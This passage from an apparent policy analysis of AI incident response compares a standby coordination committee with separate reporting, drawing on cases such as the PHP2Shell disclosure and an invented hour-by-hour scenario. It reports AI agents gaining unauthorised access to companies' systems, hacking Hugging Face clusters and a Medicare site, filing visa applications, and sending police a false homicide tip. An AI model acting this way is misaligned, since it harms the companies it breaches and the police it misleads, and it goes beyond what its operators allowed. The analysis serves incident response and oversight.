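An early alert can also speed up detection at other developers, which may search their old records more carefully when they know a competitor has just found something in its own. Anthropic reviewed its own tests that summer and found three cases, at least one of them from June, in which its model Claude had gained unauthorised access to other companies' systems. Representative Greg Casar's office later asked Anthropic whether anybody had noticed unusual network traffic before 23 July, and who, if anyone, was responsible for reading the logs (Office of Rep. Casar).

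### The visa applications and the police tip

Anthropic disclosed the 20 visa applications in October, at least four months after the first ones in May and at least one month after the last in August. It is unclear when Anthropic noticed them, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the delay came from slow detection and how much from slow disclosure. If Anthropic had found the May applications within a few weeks, it could have blocked the website before August.

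The State Department had the applications all along, but consular staff presumably cannot tell from an incomplete form that a machine sent it. A committee could have linked the two sets of records only if one side had become suspicious first. More reliable attribution of agents, which GovAI recommends, would help more here than a committee meeting.

On 18 July, another Anthropic model used a public website to send the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide (Mitchell, *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, 2026). "I may have information regarding this case," the model wrote (ABC News, *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, 2026). Anthropic detected the tip in late September, according to Hoefer. It told the police on 7 October (CBS News, *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*, 2026).

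The police therefore had a false lead for 81 days before they knew where it came from. If "late September" means after the 20th, 80% to 91% of that time passed before Anthropic knew about the tip, and a committee could not have shortened that part. Anthropic controlled the remaining 7 to 16 days and could have phoned the police without a committee.

Like the visa applications, the tip seems to have done little damage. Bonifacic (2026) reported in *An Anthropic model submitted a false homicide tip to Philadelphia police* that it does not appear to have diverted police resources. The delay would have been far more serious if the tip had led detectives to investigate an innocent person for eleven weeks.

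Slow notice was more clearly the problem in two other incidents that Fischer and Presta describe. OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had breached a statistics website for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It waited a month to tell the Australian government, and then wrote to a general public inbox. Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during a test by an outside laboratory, and did so only after the *Wall Street Journal* asked about it.

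OpenAI apologised to Australia and admitted that it should have shared its preliminary findings instead of finishing its internal investigation first. A standby committee could have avoided most of that month's delay, because its members would have had a duty officer's number and agreed beforehand to send incomplete reports. But this would have worked only if the contact list included foreign governments, and a purely American committee might well have left Australia out.

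### PHP: the cost of telling a hundred firms

PHP is free software that runs on about 70% of websites. In October 2026 the project released emergency fixes for two flaws that could let an attacker take control of a server. The flaws became known as PHP2Shell.

The longest delay came before anyone understood the danger. In 2024 a developer found the first signs of one flaw while repairing another. Every fix that PHP's security team considered had drawbacks, and some would have required changes to many other programmers' extensions. The team decided by consensus and feared choosing wrongly, so the work stalled and restarted for months. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) calls the delay "a structural failure" and says the team is moving towards majority decisions. A crisis committee would probably not have taken up the flaw in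 2024, because nobody had yet shown that an attacker could use it.

That changed on 11 August 2026.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 July | The security firm Calif begins an audit of PHP |
| 11 August | Calif reports a working attack, and OpenAI independently reports the same underlying flaw |
| 24 August and 18 September | The security firm Wiz, then OpenAI, report further ways to attack |
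| 16 October | A researcher tells the software distributor Chainguard that something is coming in PHP |
| 17 October | Chainguard receives the full details, and Amazon records an attempted attack |
| 20 October, about 15:00 UTC | The flaws' official identifiers begin to circulate online |
| 21 October, 07:41 UTC | Chainguard publishes software containing the fix |
| 21 October, 14:00 UTC | PHP releases the fixes, a day earlier than planned |

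Most of the dates come from the PHP Foundation and *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026). *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempted attacks to 17 October.

The fixes took 71 days from Calif's report. Much of that time went to programming, since the same mistake could occur in many places and missing one would have meant another release. The PHP Foundation said it could not have put several people on the work full time without its funding. As with the pandemic vaccines, money for skilled staff probably sped up the work more than a committee could have.

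The rest was coordination, which companies and the Foundation organised themselves. PHP publishes source code, and most users get the finished program through distributors such as Debian and Red Hat, so each distributor needed time to prepare. The team also helped firewall companies such as Cloudflare write rules to protect websites that had not yet installed the fix. OpenAI and Wiz contacted large cloud hosts that the PHP team did not know (Barnes, 2026, *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure*). It is unclear whether the July coordination group played any part. A government contact list might have saved the team some searching, but the private network reached most of the important firms.

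Close to 100 vendors were working to the agreed date, so enough people knew about the flaws for the secret to get out. On 20 October an anonymous post about the flaws appeared on the forum Hacker News, and the security firm watchTowr then publicly confirmed that they were real, according to Daubois (2026), in *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team*. Calif mistakenly published a video of its attack working. Nobody seems to have identified the source of the first post.

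If each firm that knows a secret has an independent 1% chance of leaking it before the release, the chance of a leak is about 18% with 20 firms (1 − 0.99²⁰) and about 63% with 100. A joint committee that also told hospitals, banks and government agencies would prepare more defenders but make a leak more likely.

AI also makes a small hint more dangerous. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said his company found the flaw on the night of the 16 October tip, using its own tools and a leading AI model with a basic instruction to look for serious flaws in PHP. An attacker who knew only the program's name might have done the same.

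Officials can help operators prepare for a patch without revealing which program has the flaw. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that on the day of the release, many operators had to work out whether they ran PHP at all, where to get the fix and how to tell that it had worked. A week earlier, an official could have asked hospitals and banks to list every server running any of twenty common programs, including PHP. That might have saved them most of a day.

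Chainguard's early release was a different kind of failure. Lorenc says other security firms had confirmed attacks by the evening of 20 October, and that disclosure guidelines allow an early release in such cases. Nils Adermann, a board member of the PHP Foundation, replied that there had been only failed attempts and that Chainguard acted without consulting the PHP team. Barnes sides with Adermann because somebody is always probing for weaknesses and the agreed release was only about six hours away.

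A committee with a named official could have settled quickly whether the evidence justified an early release, but it would also have needed a way to enforce its decision. The usual penalty is to leave a firm out of future warnings, which is a weaker threat when the firm can find flaws overnight with an AI model.

The leak was disruptive. Governments and companies took hundreds of websites offline (Greig, 2026, *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*), and Britain alone shut down more than 30 government services (TechTarget, 2026, *PHP2Shell disclosure unravels after leaks forced early patch drop*). Some of them would have gone offline to install the fixes anyway. At the end of October, Whittaker (2026) wrote in *PHP had a rough week for security* that defenders had largely averted mass hacks. The preparation probably helped, but some of the attack tools circulating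 online worked only against specially modified software, so the danger may also have been smaller than people feared. In December, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted.

For many servers, the last interval never ends. Greig cites an estimate by the security group Cisco Talos that about half of the vulnerable systems may never receive a fix. One analysis found 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, of which at least 758,000 (about 15%) used versions that the project no longer supports. A committee whose members know which small hospitals and town councils run old software could do useful work on this problem for months.

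### How AI incidents differ from shortages

The committees for the fuel, port and pandemic emergencies mostly dealt with harm their members had not caused. Oil companies, for example, did not close the Strait of Hormuz. In an AI incident, the company with the best information may also be to blame, and it can influence what others examine. OpenAI commissioned the research groups METR and Redwood Research to analyse the Hugging Face breach, but asked them to cover only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Their 91-page analysis therefore left out the weeks in which OpenAI had missed the warning signs. OpenAI described the missed signs in its own report, but nobody independent checked that account.

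AI incidents also move much faster than oil supply crises. OpenAI's agents needed less than 13 hours to gain administrator control of several of Hugging Face's computing clusters, while Australia's oil companies got permission to cooperate 20 days after the war escalated. Even a standby committee would often be too slow for the first response, which has to come from whichever firm detects the intruder.

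Anyone can see that a service station has run out of fuel, and Australian states could count the empty ones. In the AI incidents, Hugging Face could see the attack but not who was behind it, and the Philadelphia police did not know they had been dealing with an AI model. Only the developers had the records that would have shown this, and they did not check them in time. Because so few companies hold the evidence, though, a committee could reach most of those that might be responsible with a few phone calls.

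That advantage disappears when a developer has published a model's weights. OpenAI could quarantine the research model behind the breach, but nobody can recall published weights. If the agents at Hugging Face had run on a downloaded model, no developer would have had logs to match with the attack, and the investigators might never have identified the operator. The committee could then only have helped defenders block the agents and repair their systems, much as in the PHP case.

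None of the four incidents seems to have involved published weights, so the estimates above may be too optimistic for future ones.

### A hypothetical incident, hour by hour

This example and its times are invented. During a test, one developer's agent gets into the systems of a firm that hosts other companies' software. It then enters another company's systems every six hours until its developer switches it off. The developer has not noticed. Any of four major developers could be responsible.

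| Step | Separate reporting | Standby committee |
|---|---|---|
| The hosting firm notices the intruder | 10 hours (hour 10) | 10 hours (hour 10) |
| It tells an authority | 24 hours (hour 34) | 1 hour (hour 11) |
| The authority contacts the developers | 12 hours (hour 46) | 1 hour (hour 12) |
| The developers search their logs | 8 hours each, in turn, and the third finds a match (hour 70) | 8 hours, all at once (hour 20) |
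| Someone decides to switch the agent off | 4 hours (hour 74) | 2 hours (hour 22) |
| The agent stops | 1 hour (hour 75) | 1 hour (hour 23) |

**With separate reporting**, the hosting firm's lawyers spend a day working out whether the firm has to tell anyone. The firm files a report with a cybersecurity agency at hour 34, when the agent is already in six companies. Two of the others have reported something odd to their own regulators, but nobody connects the reports. The agency's analyst reads the hosting firm's report the next morning and starts asking developers whether the agent is theirs. The first two search their logs and find nothing. The third finds a match at hour 70, and its managers take four hours to agree to stop the test. The agent has entered 13 companies by the time it stops.

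**With a standby committee**, the hosting firm calls the duty officer at hour 11, using a number it tested in an exercise. At hour 12 the officer sends the intruder's addresses to all four developers, who have already agreed to search at any time of day. The law protects what they send back. One developer reports a match at hour 20. The official chairing the committee hears from that developer's engineers and orders the shutdown at hour 22, by which time the agent has entered four companies.

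The committee saves 52 hours, but not all of that requires joint membership. The quick call saves 23 hours and the officer's quick handling of it saves another 11, and a well-run agency with staff on duty at night could achieve both. Contacting all the developers at once saves 16 hours. An agency could do that with a single email, but the committee matters because it makes the developers likely to answer in the middle of the night. The faster decision saves only two hours.

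Legal reporting deadlines for developers would not have helped. From the beginning of 2027, New York and Illinois will require developers to report some incidents within 72 hours, according to Fischer and Presta. In the first version, the developer discovers the problem at hour 70, so the deadline would expire at hour 142, almost three days after the agent stopped. The laws might not cover the incident at all, since no escape so far has clearly met their definition.

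The result depends heavily on a few assumptions:

- **Detection takes ten days**, as it did at OpenAI. The agent then stops at hour 305 with separate reporting and at hour 253 with a committee, after entering 51 and 43 companies. The committee still saves 52 hours, but that is now 17% of the total and not 69%.
- **Each search takes four days**, about as long as OpenAI needed after Hugging Face's announcement. Even with a committee, the agent runs for 111 hours and enters 19 companies.
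- **The developer's own monitoring catches the agent at hour 4.** An engineer who can switch it off within an hour limits the damage to one company. If the engineer has to wait two hours for the committee's approval, the agent enters a second.

False alarms would take up engineers' time. If the duty officer sent 50 requests a year and each of the four developers put two engineers on every eight-hour search, the searches would take 3,200 hours a year, or roughly the work of two full-time employees. Companies of this size could easily spare that time, provided the requests are specific enough for engineers to keep taking them seriously.
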